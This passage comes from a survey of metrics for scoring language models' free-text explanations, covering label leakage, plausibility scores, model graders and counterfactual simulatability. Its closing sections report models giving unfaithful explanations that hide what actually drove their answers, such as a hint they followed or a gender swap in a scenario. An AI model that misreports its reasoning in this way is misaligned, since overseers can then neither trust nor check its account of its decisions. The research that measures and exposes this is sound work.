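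Jiang, Lu and colleagues measured the difference in *RORA*. They trained one T5 scorer to predict the correct answer from the question and an explanation, and another to predict it from the question alone, then computed how much the explanation raised the correct answer's average log-probability. The human-written facts raised it by 0.121. Sentences such as "The answer is True" raised it by 0.673, as did the facts followed by such a sentence, and this is probably the most that any explanation could achieve here. If the logarithms are natural, the scorers typically gave the right answer a probability of about 0.51 from the question alone, 0.58 with the facts, and nearly 1 with the bare label.

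### Should leaked content count?

Hase and colleagues don't penalize an explanation for leaking the label, because good explanations often imply it. Rejecting every explanation that leaks the label would mean rejecting nearly all the human-written ones in e-SNLI.

Jiang and colleagues think that the leaked content should earn nothing. They object that existing scores measure how easily a model can use the information in an explanation, and that ease of use is not quality. A good explanation supports the answer through some mechanism, for example a chain of deductions from accepted premises. They therefore divide an explanation R into the leak R_L and everything else, and define its quality as the usable information in the remainder, given the input X:

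S(R) = I_V(R without R_L → Y | X)

Both sides would give credit to the three facts about horses, which imply the answer. They disagree about "The answer is True", which can earn the highest possible gain in LAS. It is also hard to say where a leak ends, because "people can ride horses" comes close to stating the answer. Jiang and colleagues accept that nobody can fully separate the two parts in ordinary sentences. Their score, RORA, approximates the definition by training a scorer to ignore words that easily give the label away.

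### How RORA works

Jiang and colleagues first find the leaking words with a deliberately weak model. They train FastText, a small and fast text classifier, to predict the label from the explanation alone. They then use integrated gradients to measure how much each word contributed to the prediction, and average each word's contribution over the whole dataset. Any word above a set threshold counts as leaking. A model this small cannot follow an argument, so a word that helps it predict the label is probably a shortcut.

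In the second step, Jiang and colleagues rewrite these words for every possible label. They train a T5 model to fill in the masked words of an explanation, given the label and the question, and then run it once for each label. In the version for "false", "The answer is True" should become "The answer is False", while the question and its correct label stay the same.

T5 restores most words that have little to do with the label, because it can predict them from the question. The same tendency was the flaw in Input Marginalization, but here it helps, because T5 usually restores a word that the detector flagged by mistake.

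Next, Jiang and colleagues train a scorer Φ on all the versions together. "The answer is True" now appears both with questions whose answer is true and with questions whose answer is false, so it no longer helps. To enforce this more strongly, they add a penalty from a method called invariant risk minimisation:

loss = Σ over versions e: [ L_e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w L_e(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

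L_e is the usual training loss on version e, and the number w multiplies the scorer's output. The gradient shows whether making the scorer slightly more or less confident would reduce the loss on that version. A scorer that relies on leaked words is far too confident on the versions where those words are wrong, so the penalty is large. The constant λ weights the penalty and is 10 in the main experiments.

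Finally, they train a baseline scorer Θ on questions without explanations and subtract:

RORA = average of [ log Φ(y | x, r) − log Θ(y | x) ]

The explanations in the test keep their original wording. RORA treats vacuous text as another kind of leak that the scorer should learn to ignore. Its baseline has no vacuous sentence, unlike REV's.

### Why masking the leak fails

Masking the leaking words and scoring what is left would be simpler, but the remaining text can still reveal the label. In "Chuck Norris could ___ ride a horse", the missing word is almost certainly "not", which gives away that the answer is false. In pilot experiments by Jiang and colleagues, models learned to use clues of this kind. The positions of the masks can also reveal the label if the detector picks out different words for true and false answers. RORA therefore averages each word's contribution over the whole dataset.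 *Believing without Seeing* (2025) does use masking, to hide the answer in explanations by models that answer questions about images.

Another idea is to train the scorer on both masked and unmasked explanations and apply the invariance penalty across the two versions. Jiang and colleagues use a constructed case to show why this fails too. In it, a visible leak always gives the right answer. When the leak is masked, the answer is "true" with probability 0.9 if the rest of the explanation fits the question, and 0 otherwise. A scorer can follow the leak when it is visible and use the rest of the explanation when it is masked. This is the best strategy on both versions, so it incurs no penalty, and leaking explanations still score higher. The scorer learns not to rely on the leak only if the training data sometimes contradict it, as RORA's rewritten versions do.

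### Four scores on the same leaking texts

Jiang and colleagues compared RORA with REV, LAS and RQ on StrategyQA. In the example, the vacuous sentence is "Chuck Norris could ride a horse". A good metric should score the human-written facts about the same with and without the leak, and rank both versions above the vacuous sentence and the bare label.

| Score | Human facts | Facts and leak | Vacuous sentence | Leak only |
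|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA, with T5 | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA, with DeBERTa | 0.381 | 0.348 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| Log-probability gain without RORA's corrections | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

Only the two versions of RORA pass. With T5 as the scorer, however, the bare label still scores a third as high as the human facts. With DeBERTa, a different pretrained model, the bare label scores only about 6% as high as the facts, and the facts score much higher than they do with T5.

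LAS is undefined in two columns because every explanation there leaks the label, the case that Pruthi and colleagues had warned about. If the scorer is always right when given the bare label, the RQ row implies that it is right 59.4% of the time with the question alone, 73.2% with the human facts and 97% with the vacuous sentence. RQ therefore scores a restatement of the answer almost three times as high as the human facts.

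REV was meant to handle vacuous text, and it does give the vacuous sentence a score near zero. But it ranks the bare label highest and the human facts lowest. Jiang and colleagues point out that Chen and colleagues need a baseline sentence that does not fully determine the label. On true-or-false questions, the vacuous sentence nearly determines it, because the sentence for a false answer contains a negation. The scores fit this criticism. If the bare label makes the scorer certain of the answer, no explanation can score above about 0.147, so the scorer already gave the right answer a typical probability of 0.86 from the vacuous sentence.

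Their other criticism is that REV's scorer never receives the question, although a person would always read it before judging an explanation of the answer. As a result, just restating the question scored higher on REV than any explanation in these experiments. Subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for this, because how much the question helps the scorer depends on what other text it has.

### Agreement with people

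Jiang and colleagues also had four models explain the correct answers to 229 StrategyQA questions. Three people rated each explanation on the REV study's scale of −1 to 3.

| Score | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 (7 billion) | Flan-T5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 2.69 | 2.32 | 1.16 | 0.39 |
| RORA, with T5 | 0.283 | 0.253 | 0.100 | 0.061 |
| RORA, with DeBERTa | 0.474 | 0.459 | 0.232 | 0.132 |
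| Gain without corrections | 0.501 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.102 |
| RQ | 0.316 | 0.311 | 0.121 | 0.071 |
| LAS | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.084 | 0.027 |
| REV | −0.066 | −0.083 | −0.035 | −0.013 |

RORA ranks the four models in the same order as people did, but RQ and the uncorrected gain do too, so the corrections were not needed for this result. The models differ so much in ability that they are easy to rank. LAS matches the human order except that it swaps the top two models, while REV gives its highest score to the explanations that people liked least.

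On single explanations, which are a harder test, RORA's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings, and REV's had 0.05. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in ratings, and some of that may reflect differences between the four models rather than between good and bad explanations by the same model. REV did so badly on this dataset that beating it does not show how much the corrections contribute, and Jiang and colleagues do not report the correlation for the uncorrected gain.

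One of RORA's main weaknesses is that it does not check whether an explanation is true or consistent. If Llama had written that Chuck Norris is a champion jockey, the claim could score well because it would add new information in favour of the right answer. The ratings cannot reveal this weakness, because the instructions told the annotators to ignore factual errors too. Neither the ratings nor the scores are evidence about faithfulness, because the models were explaining answers they had been given.

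### Multiple-choice questions

CommonsenseQA questions have different answer options each time, so no single word gives away the label across the dataset. For these, Jiang and colleagues detect leaks with an LSTM that encodes the question and the options separately. They scored the human explanations from ECQA and CoS-E, and leaking texts built from the ECQA explanations:

| Score | ECQA | ECQA and leak | Vacuous sentence | Leak only | CoS-E |
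|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 1.30 | 1.33 | 0.325 | 0.025 | 0.398 |
| REV | 0.284 | 0.271 | 0.013 | −0.010 | 0.128 |
| LAS | 0.365 | 0.373 | 0.425 | 0.506 | 0.198 |
| RQ | 0.425 | 0.432 | 0.402 | 0.432 | 0.235 |

LAS ranks the bare label first, and RQ does not distinguish it from a full explanation. REV does as well as RORA here. Jiang and colleagues say this is because REV's scorer is not given the answer options, so the explanation alone does not determine the label. That reason isn't convincing for a text like "The answer is Rio de Janeiro", which states the answer.

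RORA's own results separate vacuous from human explanations less clearly on CoS-E than on StrategyQA. The vacuous sentence scores 0.325, not far below the 0.398 for the human explanations from CoS-E. Those explanations are noisy, but people wrote them to give reasons.

The 1.30 for ECQA may also come only partly from reasons. One question asks which town is known for disco. The human explanation mentions the beaches of Rio de Janeiro, then asserts that Rio is known for disco and that New York, Germany and a hotel are not. The beaches have nothing to do with disco, and the rest repeats the answer or rules out the alternatives. By Jiang and colleagues' standard, most of this text is leakage. If many ECQA explanations are like this one, their high score suggests that RORA fails to detect when an explanation leaks the answer by rejecting the other options.

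### Sensitivity to settings

Jiang and colleagues varied the two settings that a researcher must choose in RORA, using DeBERTa on StrategyQA. When they lowered the threshold for leaking words from 0.1 to 0.01, so that more words counted as leaks, the score of the vacuous sentence fell to about zero. The facts with the leak scored higher than the facts alone at 0.1 and slightly lower at 0.01.

They also tried seven values of λ between 1 and 1,000. Raising λ from 1 to 20 brought the scores of the facts with and without the leak together. Above 100, all scores fell towards zero because the scorer had also stopped using the legitimate content. The four models stayed in the correct order over a wide range of both settings, but their scores changed, so scores from studies with different settings are not comparable.

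### The label as the best possible explanation

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, start from the opposite premise, that the predicted label itself, used as the explanation, must get the highest score of all. This is one of their three requirements for a score based on simulatability. They reason that these scores measure how consistent an explanation is with the label, and no explanation is more consistent with it than the label itself. The other two requirements are that the score should change when the meaning of the text changes but not when only the wording does, and that the score of the bare label should not depend on how good the explained model is at its task.

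They tested scorers trained on gold labels, as in RQ, and on the explained model's predictions, as in LAS but without the leakage groups. Both kinds start from a pretrained T5. Their own proposal is a T5 with random initial weights, which learns only from the dataset. They reasoned that such a scorer has no prior knowledge to mix with what the explanation adds. The table gives results in percentage points of accuracy:

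| Dataset and scorer | Gain from the bare label | Change when the label's meaning changes | Gap between right and wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, gold labels | −1.70 | 40.53 | 20.18 |
| e-SNLI, predicted labels | 9.10 | 5.23 | 32.97 |
| e-SNLI, not pretrained | 54.77 | 40.83 | 1.85 |
| CoS-E 1.0, gold labels | 17.93 | 83.09 | 27.56 |
| CoS-E 1.0, predicted labels | 18.60 | 15.09 | 23.20 |
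| CoS-E 1.0, not pretrained | 23.83 | 26.21 | 5.37 |

In the last column, the pretrained scorers give the bare label scores that differ by 20 to 33 points between right and wrong predictions, although the label is equally informative in both cases. This is probably because a pretrained scorer can solve the task itself, so it predicts the explained model's right answers without help, and an explanation can improve its predictions mainly on the wrong ones. Average scores for strong and weak models are therefore not comparable, even if their explanations are equally good.

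The scorer without pretraining avoids this largely because it can barely use the sentence pair. Its gain of 54.77 points on e-SNLI means that it was right at most 45% of the time from the sentence pair alone, when guessing would give about 33%. For the pretrained scorer, which gained 9.10 points, the limit is 91%. The label can therefore improve the weaker scorer's accuracy a lot, but that scorer is also unlikely to follow a free-text argument. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is less likely to reason like the explained model. On CoS-E, the scorer trained on gold labels also reacted far more strongly to a change of meaning.

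One experiment removed human observers' prior knowledge by enciphering the questions. Five people predicted the explained model's answers to 50 questions from CoS-E, once in plain English and once with every letter replaced by the next one in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". Adding just the label to the question improved their predictions by 51.6 points in plain English and 71.6 points in cipher, presumably because people could do little with the enciphered question alone.

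No score can satisfy both *FRAME* and *RORA*, because RORA gives the bare label almost no credit by design. But Chan and colleagues' own conclusion in *FRAME* supports RORA's approach. They note that the explanation with the highest possible consistency contains very little information about anyone's reasoning, so consistency with the label is not enough to establish faithfulness or plausibility. They recommend that future work move beyond it. Their requirements are best read as a check on whether a score measures consistency properly, and meeting them does not protect a score against explanations that leak the label.

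### Leaks in tests with large models

Many newer tests use large pretrained models instead of trained scorers, and researchers have found other kinds of leaks in these tests. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) replicated and extended ConSim, a 2025 test in which a large model receives examples of a classifier's predictions with explanations, then predicts the classifier's answers for new texts without explanations. This procedure is similar to the student test of Pruthi and colleagues.

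Explanations made little difference when the scorer could see the class names. The researchers chose the test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so a scorer that always finds the gold label would agree with it 50% of the time. Given only the task description and the class names, the main scorer, Qwen-3.5-9B, reached more than 70% on several datasets, so it must have made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without knowing anything about the classifier. The content of the explanations also mattered little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated the class "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", and another gave only evidence against it, with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor". Both had an average score of 0.712.

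ConSim tries to make the scorer use the explanations by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues added a trivial explanation that only names the class, so that "Class_0" comes with the word "surgeon". It beat all the other concept-based explanations, although it contains nothing about how the classifier works. Withholding explanations from the test examples did not help, because the scorer had already learned from earlier explanations what each label stands for. Removing the class names from the explanations would not solve the problem either, since "teeth" identifies the dentists just as well. The researchers recommend including a label-leaking baseline in every such test. This seems an easy and sensible precaution for any score, because there is no evidence that a method that cannot beat the baseline conveys anything except the label.

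In long chains of thought, researchers can see when the leak happens. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, split the reasoning of stronger models into ten pieces and gave weaker models progressively more of it. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, weaker models that had to answer immediately usually became correct only after the text had stated the answer. This happened in 94.5% of the cases where the stronger model was right and the weaker one eventually answered correctly. The figure may be a little too high, because any appearance of the right number counted as a leak, even as an intermediate result.

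When the weaker models could continue the reasoning before answering, 88% of their first correct answers on AIME came before the leak. The partial reasoning was therefore useful before the leak, but forcing an immediate answer did not detect this. Scores that measure the probability of the answer right after each step have the same limitation on such problems. The pattern was weaker on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where 64.4% of the first correct forced answers came before the leak, probably because the weaker models already knew many of the answers. It was also weaker on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles whose answers have many parts, where the figure was 40.1%. However, by the time the models first got a whole puzzle right, the text had already revealed 82.8% of the parts on average.

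One response is to discard the points at which the answer is already in the text. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) does this when it recomputes its measure of how useful one model's reasoning is to another. Its leak detectors had F1 scores (which combine missed leaks and false alarms, with 1 as a perfect result) of 0.82 for mathematics, 0.75 for science questions and 0.70 for law school admission questions. The method would therefore miss a fair number of leaks and discard some legitimate steps.

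*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) uses a penalty instead. It trains a model to rewrite questions so that another model can solve them, and subtracts a fixed amount from the reward when a rewrite x′ of a question x makes the correct answer y* suspiciously easy to predict:

penalty applies if perplexity(y* | x) / perplexity(y* | x′) > τ

A small constant in the denominator, omitted here, prevents division by zero. The logarithm of this ratio is the log-probability gain per token of the answer, so the method penalises large values of the quantity that REV rewards. But a large gain does not prove a leak. With τ = 2, the method would penalise a rewrite that raised the probability of a one-token answer from 0.3 to 0.7, whether the rewrite stated the answer or supplied the one missing fact.

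## Scoring how plausible an explanation sounds

An explanation can make a label easy to predict without being convincing. To avoid collecting human ratings of how convincing explanations are, researchers have tried automatic measures such as the likelihood of the explanation's text and grades from large language models.

### The likelihood of the text

The simplest substitute is log P(e | x, y), the log-probability that a language model assigns to the explanation e after the input x and the answer y. Both this score and the pseudo-log-likelihood from a masked model mainly reflect how natural the wording is.

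As with answer options, the ranking can depend on whether we divide by length. Suppose the words of a ten-word explanation have a typical probability of 0.2, and those of a twenty-word explanation 0.3. The shorter explanation has the higher total log probability (−16.1 against −24.1), but the longer one has the higher average per word (−1.20 against −1.61). Common wording also raises the score, so a precise technical term can lower the score of an explanation that an expert would prefer.

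Likelihood is also a poor check on whether an explanation makes sense. *Vera* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which ChatGPT wrote that a marble is much less dense than mercury and would therefore sink in it. Changing "sink" to "float" would correct the conclusion but barely change the probabilities of the other words in the long sentence.

Likelihood works better for short answers than for whole explanations. Liu and colleagues needed false statements as training data, so they had a small language model generate 50 answers to each question and kept the three least likely, all with a probability below 0.15. In a sample they inspected, answers above that threshold were more often plausible. A whole explanation has no natural threshold because its probability is spread over many wordings.

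### Whether the explanation entails the answer

An entailment model receives two texts and outputs a probability for each of the three relations in SNLI. Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *ZARA*, use this to judge whether an explanation r justifies an answer â. A template for each task turns the input, explanation and answer into a premise p and a hypothesis h, and the score is the average output of three entailment models:

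plausibility = ⅓ Σₘ Pₘ(c | p, h)

Here c is the relation that a good explanation should produce. For multiple-choice questions, c is entailment. The premise is "Because" followed by the explanation, and the hypothesis is that the chosen option answers the question. For ComVE, where the model must pick the nonsensical sentence, c is contradiction. For example, "you can't drive a computer" should contradict "i drove my computer to the gas station".

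For e-SNLI, the template adds the explanation to the original premise, and c is the predicted label. In one example, the premise is that a woman in a black mesh skirt plays the guitar, and the hypothesis is that a woman is wearing black. The premise already entails the hypothesis, so even an irrelevant explanation could get a high score. ZARA does not subtract the score obtained without the explanation or mask the answer, so an explanation that just states the chosen option should score very high.

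Chen, Yen and colleagues had people judge whether a model's explanations justified its answers, then checked how often the answers were right:

| Task | Correct answers when the explanation was plausible | Correct answers when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 96.8% | 78.9% |
| Offensive posts | 91.8% | 56.4% |
| e-SNLI | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| ECQA | 77.2% | 47.6% |

Plausible explanations were associated with correct answers on all four tasks, though the difference on e-SNLI was only five points. This may be partly because people accept an explanation more readily when they agree with the answer. There were clear exceptions. One ECQA question asks where Danny might have been if he missed a flight because he stayed too long in an object made for humans to relax in. The gold label is "bed". The model answered "couch" and explained that a couch is an object made for humans to relax in, which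 is just as convincing.

Chen, Yen and colleagues sorted the explanations into four equal groups by entailment score. The median human rating generally rose from group to group, most clearly on ComVE and the offensive posts. On e-SNLI, ratings in the top group varied widely. The researchers suspect that the entailment models were responding to surface features learned from their training data.

The score was still good enough to select training data. The researchers trained a model on 48 examples, had it answer and explain new questions, then added the highest-scoring pairs to its training set and trained it again. Accuracy rose by between 2.1 and 4.7 points on the four tasks for the model with 2.7 billion parameters, but the smallest model lost 1.9 points on ECQA. The selected answers were correct more often than randomly chosen ones.

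### Trained commonsense scorers

Vera, the model of Liu and colleagues, estimates whether a statement agrees with common sense. It is the encoder of a T5 model, with about 5 billion parameters and one extra layer that turns the statement into a number z. The score is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

The constant T corrects for overconfidence. Liu and colleagues trained Vera on about 7 million statements from 19 question-answering datasets and two databases of general knowledge. The false statements combine a question with a wrong answer or replace the subject of a true statement with a random one.

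Vera was right 82% to 83% of the time on datasets it was not trained on, compared with 70% to 77% for GPT-4. The researchers note that they may have underestimated GPT-4 because they had no access to its probabilities. In a preliminary test on ChatGPT's output, Vera found 74% of the commonsense errors, and 91% of the statements it flagged were real errors.

Liu and colleagues designed Vera for single statements that can be understood on their own and that concern common sense rather than specialist or encyclopedic knowledge. Many explanations don't fit this description. For example, "She is wearing it in the picture" means little without the input, and a paragraph-long explanation gets a single score even if only one of its sentences is false.

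Vera also doesn't receive the question or the predicted answer unless the explanation contains them, so "People can ride horses" should score highly as an explanation of anything. A vacuous explanation should also score highly when the predicted answer is correct. REV builds its vacuous sentences by joining a question to its answer, and Vera's training statements include sentences built the same way, which Vera learned to score highly when the answer is right.

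### Explanations of images

*Believing without Seeing* tests such scores for people who cannot see a picture, for example because they are blind, and have to decide whether to trust a model's answer about it. A plausible explanation can mislead them. In one case, the question is what time of day a photo shows. The model answers "noon" and mentions a clock and shadows that suggest the sun is at its peak. The correct answer is "afternoon", but Vera gives the explanation a score of 0.88.

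The paper proposes two other scores. For Visual Fidelity, GPT-4o writes yes-or-no questions about the visual details in the explanation, then answers them from the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers, which is 0.50 for the photo. Contrastiveness uses an entailment model:

Contrastiveness = P(masked explanation entails the predicted answer) / Σ over options P(masked explanation entails the option)

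GPT-4o first masks every answer option in the explanation. In the example, the masked text entails "noon" with a probability of 0.98 and "afternoon" with 0.72, and the other options are close to zero, so the score is about 0.57. The masked text still implies noon because it describes the sun "at its highest point in the sky". Contrastiveness is a ratio, so it can be high even when the explanation barely supports any answer. If the probability were 0.02 for the predicted answer and 0.001 for each of three others, Contrastiveness would be 0.87.

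The researchers compared these scores with three that ignore the image, using three models and 500 questions from each of three datasets. They computed the average score for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, and the calibration error, which is the typical gap between the score and the share of answers that are right:

| Score | Right minus wrong answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
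| Simulatability | 0.100 | 0.347 |
| Informativeness | 0.004 | 0.357 |
| Commonsense plausibility (Vera) | 0.011 | 0.275 |
| Visual Fidelity | 0.106 | 0.279 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.119 | 0.254 |
| Visual Fidelity × Contrastiveness | 0.161 | 0.234 |

The first two rows do not test LAS and REV, although the paper credits the metrics in those rows to the same researchers. "Simulatability" here is the probability that the explanation entails the answer once the answer is masked. "Informativeness" is 1 if GPT-4o detects any information in the explanation beyond the question and answer, and 0 otherwise, so nearly every explanation scores 1.

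Vera may still measure plausibility well despite its low figure, since a convincing explanation of a wrong answer should get a high plausibility score. But the score is little help in deciding whether to trust the answer. For one of the three models, the researchers also tested the model's own confidence in its answer. On the easier of two datasets, the difference between right and wrong answers was 0.252, compared with 0.181 for Visual Fidelity and 0.243 for Contrastiveness. On the harder dataset, the difference for the model's confidence was only 0.055.

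In the user study, participants judged answers without the image, and exactly half of the answers were right. Each row of the table has 300 judgements, and accuracy leaves out those where participants were unsure:

| What participants saw with the explanation | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| A random number as the score | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
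| Visual Fidelity × Contrastiveness | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |

The combined score raised accuracy by 11 points. But the random number alone reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, so much of that improvement may come from people becoming more careful when they see any score. The real score's advantage is that people also rejected fewer right answers. The study did not include Vera's score, so we can't tell whether showing it would have misled people.

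### Large models as graders

The most flexible substitute is to give a large language model the input, the answer and the explanation, and ask it for a grade. What the grade measures depends on the prompt and the grader, so researchers usually compare the model's grades with human ones. They often report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

Model graders agree with people most when the question is concrete. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025) compared model graders with the majority vote of human raters on 60 explanations of forecasts and concluded that the graders could replicate human judgement well. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), model graders and 12 participants assessed 24 explanations of software failures. The graders and participants agreed well on whether an explanation identified the cause and what to do about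 it. They agreed less on whether it was brief enough, and the participants also disagreed with each other about this.

In *Believing without Seeing*, two experts, one of them an author of the paper, checked whether the details in 100 explanations matched the image. Their kappa with each other was 0.68, and the automatic score's kappa was 0.51 with one expert and 0.49 with the other. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports a human–model kappa of 0.48 on a harder question, whether a plan for testing an explanation of a network's inner workings was sound. It treats those grades as less reliable.

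Broader impressions, such as trustworthiness and coherence, are harder to grade. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) compared three graders' scores for these two qualities with the results of a user study and found no statistically significant correlation. The highest correlation was 0.498, with a p-value of 0.10. Those figures imply only about 12 data points, so the graders may be better than this result suggests. The graders' disagreement with each other is more worrying. On trustworthiness, the scores from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B had a correlation of 0.86, but Gemma 3's scores had almost no correlation with either.

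Legal explanations can be hard for people to judge too. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) studied passages extracted to explain decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. It found a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4 between the better graders and one expert, but it used only 30 documents and had wide margins of error. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), human evaluators of model-written legal explanations had a kappa of only 0.31 with each other, which limits how well a grader can agree with them.

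Graders can also accept answers too readily when given an explanation. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge whether answers to questions about images were right, with and without a short explanation. Adding the explanation lowered the share of wrong answers the models rejected from 42.4% to 29.7%, and the share of right answers they rejected from 23.3% to 12.6%. The explanations therefore made the models more likely to accept any answer, without clearly changing how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

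The content of the explanation mattered. Irrelevant generic text made the graders slightly stricter, and an explanation from a different question made them much stricter. Explanations written to persuade worked no better on average than plain justifications. The effect of explanations was largest for the eight open models, at about 20 points, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without.

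A capable grader may also mark an explanation down because the answer it explains differs from the grader's own, which would penalise a faithful explanation of a wrong answer. Knowing the right answer doesn't reliably protect a grader from being persuaded, either. Persuasive explanations caused errors even on easy questions that graders could answer by themselves, and telling graders to solve the question first helped only some of them.

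The question a grader is asked can matter more than the choice of grader. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied explanations of denied requests. In one case, a family applying for public housing has too many assets and also owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. The model's explanation mentions only the assets, which is true and convincing, but if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it will be refused again. When asked whether the reasons were correct, graders passed nearly every explanation, including those that would fail in this way. A strong grader did detect the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

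### Whether plausibility is worth measuring

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue, partly from cases like this, that explanations should be judged by whether people can act on them. They consider models' explanations of their own answers highly plausible but doubt that they are faithful. They also criticise the usual ways of measuring plausibility. A layperson may be impressed by medical terms in an explanation that a doctor would recognise as wrong, and people with different backgrounds can give different but equally valid reasons for calling a post hateful. A single average rating or reference explanation hides these differences, and so does a grader that imitates it.

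Their position on faithfulness is less clear. They write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but also that people should treat explanations as arguments to evaluate instead of accounts of the model's reasoning. For example, a doctor who can check a model's evidence for and against several diagnoses doesn't much need to know how the model arrived at it. But an auditor looking for the cause of a biased decision does need a faithful explanation. The paper is an opinion piece and does not test its proposals.

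Plausibility is most worth measuring when the reader can check the argument, or when it helps to find correct answers, as in *ZARA*. But its link with correctness may weaken as models improve. *ZARA* used small models that produced many implausible explanations, which the score could separate from the plausible ones. In *Believing without Seeing*, Vera's scores were almost the same for right and wrong answers. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a plausibility score cannot identify wrong answers if their explanations sound as good as those for right answers.

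The evidence for misplaced trust comes from a second study in *Believing without Seeing*, in which explanations made people who could not check the answers much more willing to judge them but hardly any more accurate. Seven groups judged each answer to questions from one dataset, first without its explanation and then with it. The share of answers they were unsure about fell from between 63% and 86% across the groups to between 17% and 38%. When they did make a judgement, their average accuracy rose only from about 59% to 60%, when guessing would give 50%.

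A plausibility score would count these explanations as a success, and it can't show whether they are faithful. Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between how faithful highlights are and how much they overlap with human highlights, although other work does find that plausibility and faithfulness are correlated.

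## Whether the scores detect unfaithful explanations

Suppose a question asks whether a patient with bleeding gums is more likely to lack vitamin C or vitamin K, and the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is K. A model that would otherwise answer C follows the hint and explains that blood needs vitamin K to clot. This explanation is true and supports the answer. If it raises a scorer's probability for K from 0.30 to 0.90, the log-probability gain is log 3, or about 1.10 nats. But the explanation is unfaithful because it omits the hint that changed the model's answer. If the professor had favoured C, the model could have explained that gums need vitamin C to make collagen, and that explanation would probably have scored well too.

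The score does not detect unfaithful explanations because it is computed only from the input, the explanation, the scorer and the explained model's answer. If two models give the same answer for different reasons, the same explanation gets the same score for both, even when it is faithful to only one. LAS differs slightly because its scorer trains on the explained model's predictions. The scorer can learn which answers the model tends to give, but the training data contain nothing about how the model reached them.

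Using the gold label as the target doesn't solve the problem, because the score then depends on whether K is correct, not on why the model chose it. Correcting for label leakage can even favour the unfaithful explanation. "I chose K because the professor suggested it" is faithful, but it gives away the answer and contains no medical reason. A score that excludes leaked content, as RORA's is meant to, would probably be near zero for this explanation, while the unfaithful remark about clotting would keep most of its gain.

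### Predicting answers to new inputs

One reply to this objection is to have the scorer predict the model's answers to other inputs. An explanation that helps an observer do this must carry some information about the model. In the example, the new input could be the same question without the professor's opinion. An observer who had read the clotting explanation would expect the model to answer K again, but the model would answer C. An observer who had read that the model followed the professor would be less likely to make this mistake. An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to counterfactuals, which are changed versions of the original input.

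Mayne, Kang and colleagues summarise a test of this kind in a post on LessWrong, an online forum. They give a predictor model a question and the explained model's answer to it, and ask it to predict the explained model's answer to a related question. The predictor does this with and without the explanation. Their measure, Normalised Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the share of the gap to perfect prediction that the explanations close:

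NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, NSG is one third, because accuracy rose by 10 of a possible 30 points. The predictor knows the original answer both with and without the explanation, so an explanation that only repeats the answer doesn't raise the score. This removes the simplest kind of label leakage without having to identify which words leak the label.

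The researchers tested 18 explained models with five predictors, ranging from the open gpt-oss-20b to Gemini 3 Flash, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Explanations significantly improved prediction for all 18 models and removed up to a third of the predictors' errors. The gains were notably lower for two very small models, Qwen 3 0.6B and Gemma 3 1B, but were not consistently higher for large models than for medium-sized ones.

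These gains alone don't show that the explanations contain anything specific to the model, because a sensible explanation from any source might help, for example by adding background knowledge. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same original answer. In every family, the models' own explanations helped the predictors more, even when the other model was stronger. This directly answers the objection that a scorer responds only to good arguments for the label, because a stronger model should supply arguments at least as good.

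The result could still hold if the explanations misdescribe the model's reasoning. For instance, an explanation's wording may reveal how unsure the model was, and an unsure model is more likely to change its answer on a related question. The researchers mention two possible reasons why a model's own explanations could be more informative. Models may be able to observe and report their reasoning, or they may simply have learned facts about their own behaviour during training.

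NSG is also an average, so it doesn't show whether any single explanation is faithful. In one case, GPT-5.2 made a moral decision and explained that it does not take active measures that cause harm. When the researchers swapped the genders in the scenario, it chose an active measure that caused harm. Its explanations never mentioned gender. The researchers use the term "egregious unfaithfulness" for explanations that lead all five predictors to the wrong prediction. Requiring all five to be wrong makes it less likely that one weak predictor is at fault.

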